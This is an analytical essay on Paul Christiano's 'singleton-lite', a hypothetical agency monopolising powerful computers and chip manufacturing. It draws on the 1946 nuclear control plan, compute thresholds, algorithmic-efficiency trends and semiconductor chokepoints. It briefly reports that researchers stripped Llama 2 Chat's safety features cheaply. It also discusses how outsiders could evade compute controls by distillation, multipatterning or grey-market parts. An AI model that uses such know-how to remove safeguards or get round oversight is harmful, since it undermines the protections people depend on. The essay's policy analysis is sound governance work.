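# Singleton-lite: one agency with a monopoly on powerful computing and manufacturing

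## What a singleton-lite is and where the idea comes from

A singleton-lite is a hypothetical agency that alone controls powerful computers and the industry that makes them, while the rest of society runs itself. The idea comes from a few-paragraph comment by Paul Christiano in an online discussion of his essay *Handling destructive technology* (2016). Christiano researches how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. He left open whether the agency would be a state, a treaty organisation or something else. The name suggests a smaller version of the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

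### Bostrom's singleton

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not count as the highest level if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

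A world government would meet this definition, whether it were a democratic republic or a dictatorship. So would a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nobody else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also gives an example with no central organisation, in which a moral code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code, and can check on and punish those who break it, joining benefits even someone who doesn't care about its content. The code could then spread to everyone, and Bostrom would count the result as a singleton if the code prescribed enough to steer the behaviour of world society as a whole.

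Bostrom wanted a single word for these arrangements because all of them can solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but anyone who held back alone would be worse off. His main example is arms races. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

A singleton might also govern so lightly that its subjects would hardly notice it. Bostrom imagined a machine acting as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security and little else, while the people living under it pursued different aims. He thought some singletons would behave like large bureaucracies, including by expanding their own powers, but he warned against assuming that all of them would.

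Christiano's agency is "lite" in the scope of its control. It holds one sector of the economy, the controlled sector, and claims no authority over taxation, territory or anything else in Bostrom's second power. Gentleness alone would not set it apart, since a full singleton might be gentle too. The first power, fending off challengers, is harder to give up, because an agency without it would soon lose its monopoly. Bostrom described something close to this when he discussed how a singleton might form. He wrote that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies essential to its security.

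### The argument behind the 2016 exchange

Christiano's essay, published on 14 November 2016, defends work on AI control, his name at the time for the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want. It responds to the argument that such work can only delay disaster. According to that argument, people may sooner or later invent something so destructive that a single careless or malicious user could ruin everything, and the only protection would be to make sure that nobody used it. If the world learns to do that before it develops powerful AI, it can also keep anyone from building dangerous AI, and solving AI control will turn out not to have mattered. If the world never learns, something else will destroy it later, even if AI control is solved. Christiano accepted that AI control would only bring a delay, but he thought the work was still well worth doing, largely because powerful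 AI that people can control would make it easier to coordinate against destructive technologies.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen has since argued, in *ASI existential risk*, that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is that it would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. He treats losing control of the system as a secondary concern. If he is right, even a perfectly obedient AI leaves open the question of who may use it and for what, and a singleton-lite is one answer.

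How much is the delay worth? In a separate exchange Christiano offered what he called a very crude model. Let P1 be the probability that the world coordinates before anyone develops AI that would be catastrophic without AI control. Let P2 be the probability that it coordinates before the next destructive technology after that. If no such later technology exists, solving AI control is worth 1 − P1, because it saves every world that had failed to coordinate in time. If one does exist, solving AI control saves only the worlds that put the extra time to use, so its value drops to P2 − P1. Christiano argued that this drop is at most a factor of two:

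P2 − P1 ≥ ½ × (1 − P1)

Dividing both sides by 1 − P1 shows that the inequality holds exactly when a world that has not coordinated before AI has at least an even chance of doing so afterwards, before the next catastrophe. If P1 is 20% and that chance is exactly one half, AI control raises the probability of survival by 80 percentage points if there is no other threat, and by 40 points if there is one.

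The person he was debating thought a probability of one half seemed really high. Christiano's essay had argued only that AI could help coordination about as much as it helps destruction, and it is hard to derive even odds from that. If AI speeds up both equally, the odds stay roughly the same, and nobody had shown that they were even to begin with. The model also treats "coordinating" as a single event, with no description of what it would look like.

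Christiano listed the essay in *My recent posts*, a roundup of his writing for the forum LessWrong, and described it as explaining the upside of AI control if we must eventually build a singleton anyway. One commenter doubted that getting the world in order beforehand would make AI control unnecessary, because arrangements that restrain agents of human ability might fail against a superhuman one. Christiano replied that in a world fully in order, nobody would get as far as building a powerful unsafe AI, so people would be safe even if building one would destroy the world at once.

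That level of order seemed basically impossible to one reader unless AI did widespread, extremely intrusive work. Christiano replied that if coordination does depend that heavily on AI, then AI that people can control is even more valuable, which supports the essay's argument. But he also disputed the premise, because he thought it was easy to imagine a world much like ours in which one agency, the singleton-lite, had "exclusive access to post-1950 technology".

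The idea began as a counterexample. Someone had said that a singleton could not exist without pervasive AI, and Christiano described a version that perhaps could. When another commenter called this a nightmare and said they would prefer destruction by AI, he replied that he had said only that we can imagine such an agency, not that we should try to create one.

### Three links from AI down to chemistry

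Christiano's description is a chain of dependencies that is easier to follow with a few terms from the chip industry. A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips by building microscopic circuits in layers on silicon discs. A datacenter is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers, with the electricity and cooling to run them together. Compute is computing power, measured by the number of operations performed or the number of chips of some reference type. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that very few firms or sites can perform and that is slow to replace. For example, making a machine that every advanced fab needs would be a chokepoint if only one company knew how to build it and a rival would need many years to copy it.

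The chain has three links:

1. Nobody else can run an AI, because the agency controls all the powerful computers.
2. Nobody else can build powerful computers, because it controls all semiconductor manufacturing.
3. Nobody else can build a fab, because it controls all powerful manufacturing and chemical synthesis.

Control of each link blocks a way around control of the one above it. Someone shut out of the datacenters might try to build a computer, someone without chips might try to build a fab, and someone without a fab would have to start from machine tools and chemicals.

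The link between AI and powerful computers depends on software as well as hardware. One reader noticed the assumption that powerful AI requires a mature industrial process that is hard to start from scratch, and is not something anyone with a programming environment could create. The reader thought any comparison with nuclear weapons began to break down at this point. Enriching uranium requires physical equipment, but a better algorithm can reduce the compute that a task requires, perhaps far enough for the machines still in private hands to manage it. The agency could then control every fab on Earth and still fail to achieve the purpose of its monopoly.

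The dependence of computers on fabs looks much firmer, at least for new computers. But existing chips keep working no matter who owns the factory that made them, so the agency would have to take control of existing machines as well as production. A similar problem occurs at every level. For example, existing fabs can keep making chips for as long as their spare parts and chemicals last, even if nobody can build another fab.

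The agency's reach becomes very wide at the bottom of the chain. Fabs need precise machinery and extremely pure materials, but so do many other industries, and a rule covering all "powerful manufacturing and chemical synthesis" would affect medicine, farming and transport. Christiano did not define "powerful", which appears in every link, so how much the agency controls depends largely on where it draws that line.

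The bottom link also works differently from the others. Nobody can build a modern computer without chips, but people without advanced manufacturing can develop it, given enough time. Nobody had a chip fab in 1950, yet the industry of that time led to the first ones. The obstacle to getting around the agency is therefore the size of the effort and the time it would take, since anyone who tried would have to rebuild a large part of an industrial economy. Christiano seems to have seen this, because right after describing the chain he asked how big such an effort would have to be.

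An earlier version of the argument, the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, concludes that global regulation of chip factories (fabs) could delay brain emulation, the running of a copy of a human brain on a computer. Moore's law is the long-running trend by which chips hold ever more transistors, and the essay argues that changes in this trend can affect which kinds of software people create, including AI. It also argues that the semiconductor industry is extremely centralised physically and that its central facilities are highly vulnerable, so whoever can affect those facilities can steer the trend. Christiano's agency would go a good deal further, since it would own or command the industry and intend to keep it. Both arguments assume that advanced computing depends on a small number of physical places that a government can reach.

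### A monopoly like the state's, with a movable date

Christiano asked his readers to picture something like a modern state's effective monopoly on violence. Such a state prevents any private group from raising an army that could stand up to its own, but it does not run its citizens' lives. Its monopoly is effective even though it does not prevent every punch or murder. By the same standard, a singleton-lite could tolerate a hobbyist etching crude circuits in a garage, provided no one built an industry that could produce powerful computers.

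The comparison shows how exclusive control of one thing can coexist with freedom in most others. Christiano relied on it when readers called the agency a dictatorship. He saw no reason why it would be one any more than any government is, and pointed out that democracies also make and enforce laws. The comparison is less helpful on geography. A state's monopoly stops at its border, beyond which other states have their own armies, but a singleton-lite's monopoly has to hold everywhere, including in countries that don't want to take part. Readers also asked how anyone could remove such an agency from power. The comparison doesn't settle this, since both elected governments and tyrants have held monopolies on violence.

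The phrase "post-1950 technology" caused much of the alarm. Taken literally, it would give the agency control of everything with a transistor in it, and one critic listed what people would lose, from the internet to nearly all of modern medicine. Christiano answered that the date was only an analogy. Nobody was going to return the world to 1950, but people could end up with an agency that controlled, for example, all post-2040 technology. A defender of the idea compared it to forming the agency in 1935 to control technology that would arrive after 1950, except that the process would happen gradually at some point in our own future.

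On that reading, the agency mostly withholds things that people have never had. This is milder than confiscation and probably easier to carry out, because no one privately owns the forbidden machines yet. But it works only if the agency exists before the dangerous technology does, since an agency founded later would have to collect machines already in use.

### What has to be true for it to work

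Christiano's sketch combines three claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

One is that the important sites are few enough to defend. He wrote that the agency mostly needs to defend factories, fabs, datacenters and the like. *Slowing Moore's Law* offers some support with its claim that chip manufacturing is extremely centralised. It also observes that fabs are vulnerable to states but not to small groups such as terrorists, which it calls counterintuitive. The agency would then have little to fear from saboteurs, and if it had the strength of a state, it could seize the fabs in the first place, but another state could seize them too. How defensible the sites are therefore depends on whether any hostile power remains outside the agency. It also depends on how much of the supply chain one includes, since there are far fewer advanced fabs than chemical plants.

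Christiano also argued that a parallel industry, meaning fabs or plants outside the agency's control, would be too large to hide. He thought the agency would have to use force against criminals who tried to build one, but doubted that finding them would take especially invasive surveillance. The agency would only need to watch for groups of hundreds of criminals working together, he argued, which governments already do. He gave no calculation for that figure. It is plausible as a minimum for rebuilding a fab and the industries that supply it, and the true minimum could be far higher, which would strengthen his argument. His argument would be weaker if better tools let a much smaller group do the work, as they might, or if the group were a government, with territory to build on and police to keep inspectors out.

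One reader then observed that the world already restricts nuclear technology in roughly this way, without any obvious large loss of liberty. A commenter called Lumifer asked how well that had worked with North Korea. The reply was that the controls had stopped most actors, though not all. That is a respectable record for most purposes, but it falls short of the standard Christiano had set a few comments earlier. He had said that a world in order would survive even the existence of a technology whose first use would destroy it, which would require stopping every actor.

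The remaining claim is that ordinary life can go on. Christiano described a world like ours, and the reader who raised the nuclear comparison suggested that regulated companies and laboratories could use powerful computers so long as they showed that they weren't building AI, just as regulated power stations supply civilians with nuclear energy. This is less strict than exclusive access, since outsiders can use the machines under supervision. It is also more comfortable, but it gives the agency more people to supervise.

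It is hard to choose a cut-off date that supports both the claim about hiding and the claim about ordinary life. With a cut-off of 1950, the monopoly looks very secure, because a conspiracy with 1950s tools would need decades and a workforce the size of a small nation's to reach a modern fab, but life would be much poorer. If the cut-off is 2040, people keep nearly everything they are used to, but the rest of the world then has the technology of 2039, which may be only a few steps short of whatever the agency is guarding. Much of the intuitive appeal of Christiano's picture comes from how long a conspiracy would need in the 1950 version, while his defence against the charge of dystopia relies on the 2040 version. A workable singleton-lite would need a cut-off that kept both security and living standards high enough, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

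### The alternative of watching everyone

Christiano contrasted the singleton-lite with surveillance as another way to reach the same safety. People could keep their powerful computers, with no special control over technology, but they would be watched closely enough to catch anyone who tried to do harm with them. He thought the sceptical reader had this alternative in mind, and he did not think it required especially sophisticated AI either. Cheap AI of human ability would certainly be enough to watch every living person, and much less capable systems could presumably do the vast majority of the monitoring. Bostrom had also listed better surveillance among the technologies that might help a singleton to form.

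Christiano thought people would be much better off if nobody had powerful computers than if everyone had them and lived under that degree of surveillance. He did not spell out his reasons, but two seem plausible. An agency that guards an industry has to look for large projects, which leave traces such as buildings, power lines and payrolls, while preventing misuse requires watching what individuals do in private. A singleton-lite that overlooks a secret group also has more chances to notice it, because the group still needs years of construction. A surveillance state may get no second chance if it overlooks one person who already owns the dangerous machine.

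The preference is weaker than it looks if the agency turns out to need both. If a parallel industry became small enough to fit in a warehouse, finding it would require something close to the general surveillance that the singleton-lite was supposed to avoid. Christiano argued that excluding people from powerful computers doesn't involve AI in a critical way, but that powerful AI would make the whole arrangement significantly easier. It was not clear to him that anyone could run a stable singleton-lite without significant progress on AI control.

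## Choosing what the agency must control

Since Christiano left "powerful" undefined, the agency's founders would have to decide which computers, factories and chemical plants to take. They could take everything invented after a certain year, or every facility of a certain kind, such as chip fabs. Or they could take only the machines above a certain amount of compute.

A cutoff date is easy to announce, but it is a poor guide to danger. It covers harmless inventions along with harmful ones, and it ignores quantity, although enough of the older, permitted chips wired together might outperform a forbidden machine. In the 2016 forum discussion *Recent AI control posts*, one participant saw no qualitative distinction between any computer and a giant one, and another asked whether there was one between any bomb and a nuclear bomb. A nuclear bomb does differ in kind, because it needs uranium or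 plutonium. But a giant computer has much the same parts as a small one, only more of them, so a rule that separates the two has to use some measure of quantity.

Defining the agency's control by type of facility makes it easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a building is a fab. But it also covers a great deal of production that nobody fears. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that high-end AI chips for datacenters made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. An agency that owned every fab to control that tiny fraction would also have to make the chips for the world's cars and washing machines.

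A capacity threshold is much narrower. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes more compute than any other part of development. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, which puts it out of reach of any individual or university laboratory. The drawback is that the compute needed to do something dangerous keeps falling.

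### The line drawn for nuclear energy in 1946

In January 1946 the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run all dangerous activities and leave the safe ones to nations and their citizens.

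The consultants thought they could draw such a line because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, the self-perpetuating splitting of atoms that releases nuclear energy. They did not expect any discovery to change that. Thorium could also yield explosive material, but only with uranium to start the process. Both metals occur in high concentrations only in special geological conditions, and in 1946 neither had much commercial use.

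An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations":

1. obtaining the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity;
3. using those materials to make weapons.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved even one of the problems of making a bomb. A uranium mine qualified, even though making a bomb also requires a good deal of other plant. The list covered prospecting, mining, refining, enrichment, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The consultants exempted amounts of material too small to matter for a weapon, and plants that produced too slowly.

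The consultants considered it safe to use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, to run small research reactors and, with less confidence, to run power reactors on "denatured" fuel. These activities still depended on the authority, because only its dangerous plants could make the fuel. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, so about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly.

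The consultants had first considered a simpler plan in which nations would run their own plants, promise not to build bombs, and accept inspections. They rejected it unanimously. Much of the work is the same for power and for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the operators' intentions. A single gas diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individuals as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able people would want a job that consisted largely of looking for bad faith. They also thought that a body with only police functions would fall behind the technology, and that inspectors couldn't search intelligently for a factory if they didn't know the principle it worked on. And nations that each ran dangerous plants would suspect one another, which would give them a reason to cheat.

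Exclusive ownership makes inspection easier. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal whatever its purpose, so finding one is an unambiguous warning. The consultants kept inspection in the plan, mainly for raw materials, but expected to need far less of it. Christiano's agency would have the same advantage, because any outsider's fab would be a violation and nobody would have to find out what its chips were for.

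Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. It means mixing the explosive form of an element with another isotope (a variant of the same element) that spoils it for bombs but leaves it usable as fuel. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so separating them takes an industrial plant. The consultants thought a nation that seized the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

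Within weeks, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, issued a clarification through the State Department (April 1946). They wrote that denaturing could not provide safety by itself, and that in some cases it would not prevent a weapon but only make it much less effective. They thought that building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but that it would be unwise to count on even one year if such plants might already exist.

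The idea later held up for uranium but failed for plutonium. Reactor fuel low in uranium-235 still cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment. But in 1962 the United States successfully tested a nuclear explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the isotopes that were supposed to spoil it. It disclosed the test in 1977. A boundary that assumed such plutonium was unusable would have let nations hold weapons material.

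Barnard and colleagues warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They wanted the authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to know when the line had moved. They also asked how the authority could take an activity back from nations once a discovery made that activity dangerous, but they left the question open. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented to the United Nations.

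### The same tests applied to computing

Someone who wants to build a forbidden AI needs chips, a working system that combines enough of them, and knowledge of how to train a model on it. Fabs, large datacenters and research into training methods each supply one of these, so each would be dangerous by the 1946 tests. Christiano's sketch gives the agency the fabs and datacenters but does not mention the research.

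The clause about subtle alterations would make the controlled sector very large. A datacenter that renders films might need little more than new software to start training AI. Sastry and colleagues saw no fundamental barrier to training a model on many linked gaming processors, though with some loss of performance. Almost any modern computer could therefore contribute something, and keeping laptops and phones out of the agency's control would depend mostly on the exemption for small quantities.

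Computing has a rough equivalent of denatured fuel. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would communicate at full speed only within a pre-authorised group, so an owner could use a few of them normally but could not join thousands into a large training system. The agency could sell such chips to the public. The experience with plutonium suggests that the restriction would only delay a well-equipped opponent, so the agency would need to estimate how long that opponent would take to remove it or find a training method that works despite it.

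The comparison is weakest on whether there is a fixed minimum requirement. The 1946 consultants expected enrichment to become cheaper, but they were confident that every route to a bomb would still start with uranium. A dangerous AI model will always need some computer, but no known law sets a minimum size for that computer.

### Why hardware, and what that leaves out

Even so, hardware is easier to control than the other inputs to an AI system. Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for this in 2024. They compared compute with data, algorithms, talent and trained models on four properties: detectability (how easily outsiders can notice something), excludability (how easily its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiability (how easily anyone can measure it) and supply-chain concentration (how few suppliers there are).

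| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Most of the differences arise because chips are physical objects. Only one user at a time can use a given chip's computing power, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Once someone has published a data set or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

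A trained model is also just a file. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, while running it takes only a few. The files for the largest openly available models total about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies along the way, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett considers this the main reason to prevent the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards. A singleton-lite founded after someone had trained such a model would also need to control very small computers.

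A monopoly on large machines would also miss two kinds of AI model. The first is existing models, which can be cheaply modified to make them more dangerous. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. The second is specialised models, some of which need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what general models like GPT-4 required. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute would not reliably cover either kind.

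### How a fixed threshold decays

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C operations today, and that better algorithms and data divide the requirement by a factor g each year. After t years it is

C / gᵗ

If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will have fallen a thousandfold after t = ln 1,000 / ln g years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses g = 3, which gives about 6.3 years. A training run that once needed 10,000 chips would then need ten.

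More recent estimates of g vary widely. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the results of a contest to train small language models quickly and finds about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

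| Estimate | g per year | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 14.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 6.3 |
| Ho | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.0 (10.0 to 1.8) |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.7 |

Ho's figure is probably the best single guess, since it draws on several methods and tries to include the later stages of training, which most other estimates leave out. It halves the time that g = 3 allows. But Ho calls the evidence shoddy, and the estimates don't all measure the same thing. An agency would care most about the smallest machine on which an outsider could reach a dangerous capability by any means. That is closest to what MIRI measured, so the high figures are hard to dismiss.

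All of these numbers come from a period when AI companies kept building bigger computers, and g might be much lower if nobody outside the agency could. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 and finds only a 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale. At that rate, about 9% a year, a thousandfold fall would take 77 years.

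Planning on 77 years would be rash. The scale argument extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a long shortage of compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms suited to small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

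The agency would also influence g through what it allowed outsiders to use. Distillation saves compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Outsiders could distill the agency's best models if it let the public query them, so withholding access would deny them one of the main shortcuts.

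How much the decay matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute capability or from its capability relative to the agency's own AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that a fixed level of capability becomes cheaper every year while the most advanced level keeps getting more expensive, so the owner of the largest computers could stay ahead. Staying ahead would be enough if the agency's AI could defend against weaker systems, but it would not help much against a model that could design a pathogen, if the pathogen was just as deadly however powerful the agency's AI was.

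### Lower the threshold, restrict research or freeze hardware

The most direct response is to lower the threshold as the requirement falls. This leaves science free and requires no new powers. Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing such limits at least once a year. With g = 10, the agency would have to divide the limit by ten at each annual review to keep up. A limit that began at 10,000 chips would reach a single chip after four years, or after a little over eight with g = 3. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point before then, for example once one consumer graphics processor was enough. Lowering the threshold also means confiscating machines that people bought legally, so the agency could no longer claim that it only withheld things nobody had ever owned.

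Restricting research would deal with the cause of the decay. Barnett argues that governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that these should ideally cover only work on general capabilities and on training across scattered machines. Relatively few people can advance the field at present, so inspectors might keep track of them and interview them regularly. Their small number would also make it hard for a government to recruit the best of them for a secret programme unnoticed. The 1946 plan is a loose precedent, since it reserved research on atomic explosives for the authority.

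Yet the same consultants wrote that any effort to confine the inquiring mind was "doomed to failure", and they left nearly all other nuclear research open. Research on algorithms leaves far fewer physical traces than a uranium mine. Researchers can move to countries that refuse inspection, and governments may not open their classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve little. A ban would also change the nature of the agency, which would have to control what people may study and publish. If the agency did the research itself to know where the line lay, a single leak of its results could lower the requirement for everyone.

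The monopoly on computers might make a broad ban unnecessary. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, outsiders without large computers would make slow progress even if they could publish freely. This is less likely to hold for improvements in data, or for a new approach that works on small computers from the start.

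The remaining option is to halt hardware progress, at least for outsiders. The agency would own the fabs, so it could stop selling better chips, which is much easier than policing ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 1.3. But people could still buy more of the old chips, so the agency would have to limit quantity too. The freeze would also deny better computers to hospitals, engineers and everyone else who had no interest in building AI.

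The effect of freezing chips depends heavily on g. If algorithms improve tenfold a year (g = 10) and chips 1.3-fold, the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year and reaches a thousandth of its starting level in 2.7 years. Freezing the chips extends that to 3.0 years, a delay of about four months. If algorithms improve by only 9% a year, the same freeze extends the time from about 20 years to 77. An agency would therefore gain little from stopping hardware progress unless algorithmic progress had already slowed, either because of a ban or because outsiders lacked the machines to make such progress.

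## Taking control of chip manufacturing

An agency that wanted to ration chips, or stop improving them, would first have to control the companies that make them. The world has hundreds of chip factories, but only a handful of firms can do the hardest steps in making advanced chips, so the agency could start with those firms.

### From a design file to a finished chip

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei use specialised software to lay out the tens of billions of transistors in an AI chip. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, make most of this software. Even Intel's Pentium 4, a far simpler chip, took hundreds of engineers five years to design, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. But design needs no rare equipment, and a thief can copy both the design files and the software. Many Chinese firms design chips with modified versions of older programs, according to *Explaining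 all the US semiconductor export controls*, a guide from early 2025.

A fab then builds the circuits one layer at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines, and it relies on optics from Zeiss in Germany. *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (Yglesias, 2022) suggested that governments could use ASML to gain some control over AI, because the company had taken 17 years and $9 billion to develop the technology.

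Many chip layers need only the previous generation of machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which shines longer-wavelength light through a film of water. ASML dominates this market too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts its share at 98.7%, or about 130 machines in a typical year.

Between exposures, other machines etch the wafer, deposit new films on it and check it for faults. TSMC in Taiwan is the best at running this process. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger writes that no single employee knows how to run the process, only the company as a team, and that this has protected TSMC from Chinese industrial espionage. He places Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind, and China's best chipmaker, SMIC, further back.

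An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

The replacement times below are rough estimates for a capable newcomer. Except in the lithography row, they assume the newcomer can buy the machines.

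| Step | Who can do it in 2026 | Where | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei and others | Many places, mostly in the US | 2 to 5 years, less with stolen designs |
| EUV machines | ASML | One main assembly site, in the Netherlands | 10 years or more |
| Leading-edge wafer processing | TSMC; Samsung and Intel close behind | Taiwan, South Korea, US | 4 to 10 years |
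| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China trying to catch up | Mostly South Korea | 3 to 6 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with several smaller rivals | Mostly Taiwan | 1 to 3 years |

### How short the agency's list could be

Suppose the agency wanted only to stop anyone else from making chips at today's leading edge. It could leave design, memory and packaging alone, because they are of little use to a rival who cannot process wafers. It would need:

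1. ASML's assembly plant, the Zeiss works that supplies its optics, and the few factories that make its lasers and light sources;
2. the EUV machines now in the fabs of TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron;
3. the spare parts for those machines, and the engineers who install and repair them;
4. enough of the leading chipmakers' process engineers to keep their knowledge from going elsewhere.

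That comes to perhaps twenty sites and tens of thousands of people, in half a dozen countries, all of them the United States or its partners. This count leaves out chips already sold and the speciality chemicals that fabs use, which raise separate problems.

The list gets much longer because a rival can, to some extent, do without EUV. A fab can print one fine layer in several passes of a DUV machine, which is called multipatterning. SMIC makes its most advanced chips this way. Each extra pass takes up machine time and adds alignment errors, so the chips are more expensive and more of them are defective, but a government that wants AI badly enough may accept that. The agency would therefore need to control the immersion DUV machines as well. At 130 a year, a decade of sales comes to 1,300 machines, many of which make ordinary chips for phones and cars.

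Controlling the supply of lithography machines would probably give an agency more power than controlling the fabs. Whoever controls that supply decides who can open a new fab anywhere, while whoever seizes a fab still needs parts and specialists from abroad to run it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, relies on this leverage. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese firms and ban anyone from servicing the ones they have. Tom's Hardware points out that China makes all its advanced chips with those ASML machines.

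A well-stocked fab might keep running for years after service was withdrawn, with falling output. Chinese fabs have prepared for this by hiring third-party engineers and buying grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, sometimes combining parts from several machines. An agency that had to stop production quickly would need another method.

### What is too large to hide

TSMC's Arizona site shows roughly what a leading fab requires. In 2024 the company planned three fabs there for about $65 billion, with about 6,000 permanent staff and more than 20,000 construction jobs. The first took more than three and a half years to go from groundbreaking in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024, even though TSMC already knew the process and could buy the machines. *The Silicon Leash*, by dnhkng, gives a similar cost of $20 billion to $40 billion per fab, and argues that even a superintelligent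 AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years.

Construction on this scale is hard to hide. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Intel's figures for an earlier fab, which required 24,000 tons of steel rebar, the largest land-based crane in the world and about 10.5 million hours of labour, or roughly 5,000 people working for a year. One fab of that era drew 55 to 65 megawatts, about as much power as 50,000 American homes use. Christiano's figure of hundreds of criminals is much too low for a project like this.

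One person can make a simple chip at home. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage in 2021. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors.

Older commercial fabs would be difficult to control. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a count of 20 manufacturers able to make 130-nanometre chips, a generation from around 2001, but only five able to make chips at 20 to 22 nanometres, the most advanced in 2012. (The numbers are names for generations of technology, and smaller is newer.) More than a dozen countries can make the older kinds, and cars, power grids and medical equipment depend on those chips, so the agency could hardly shut the fabs down.

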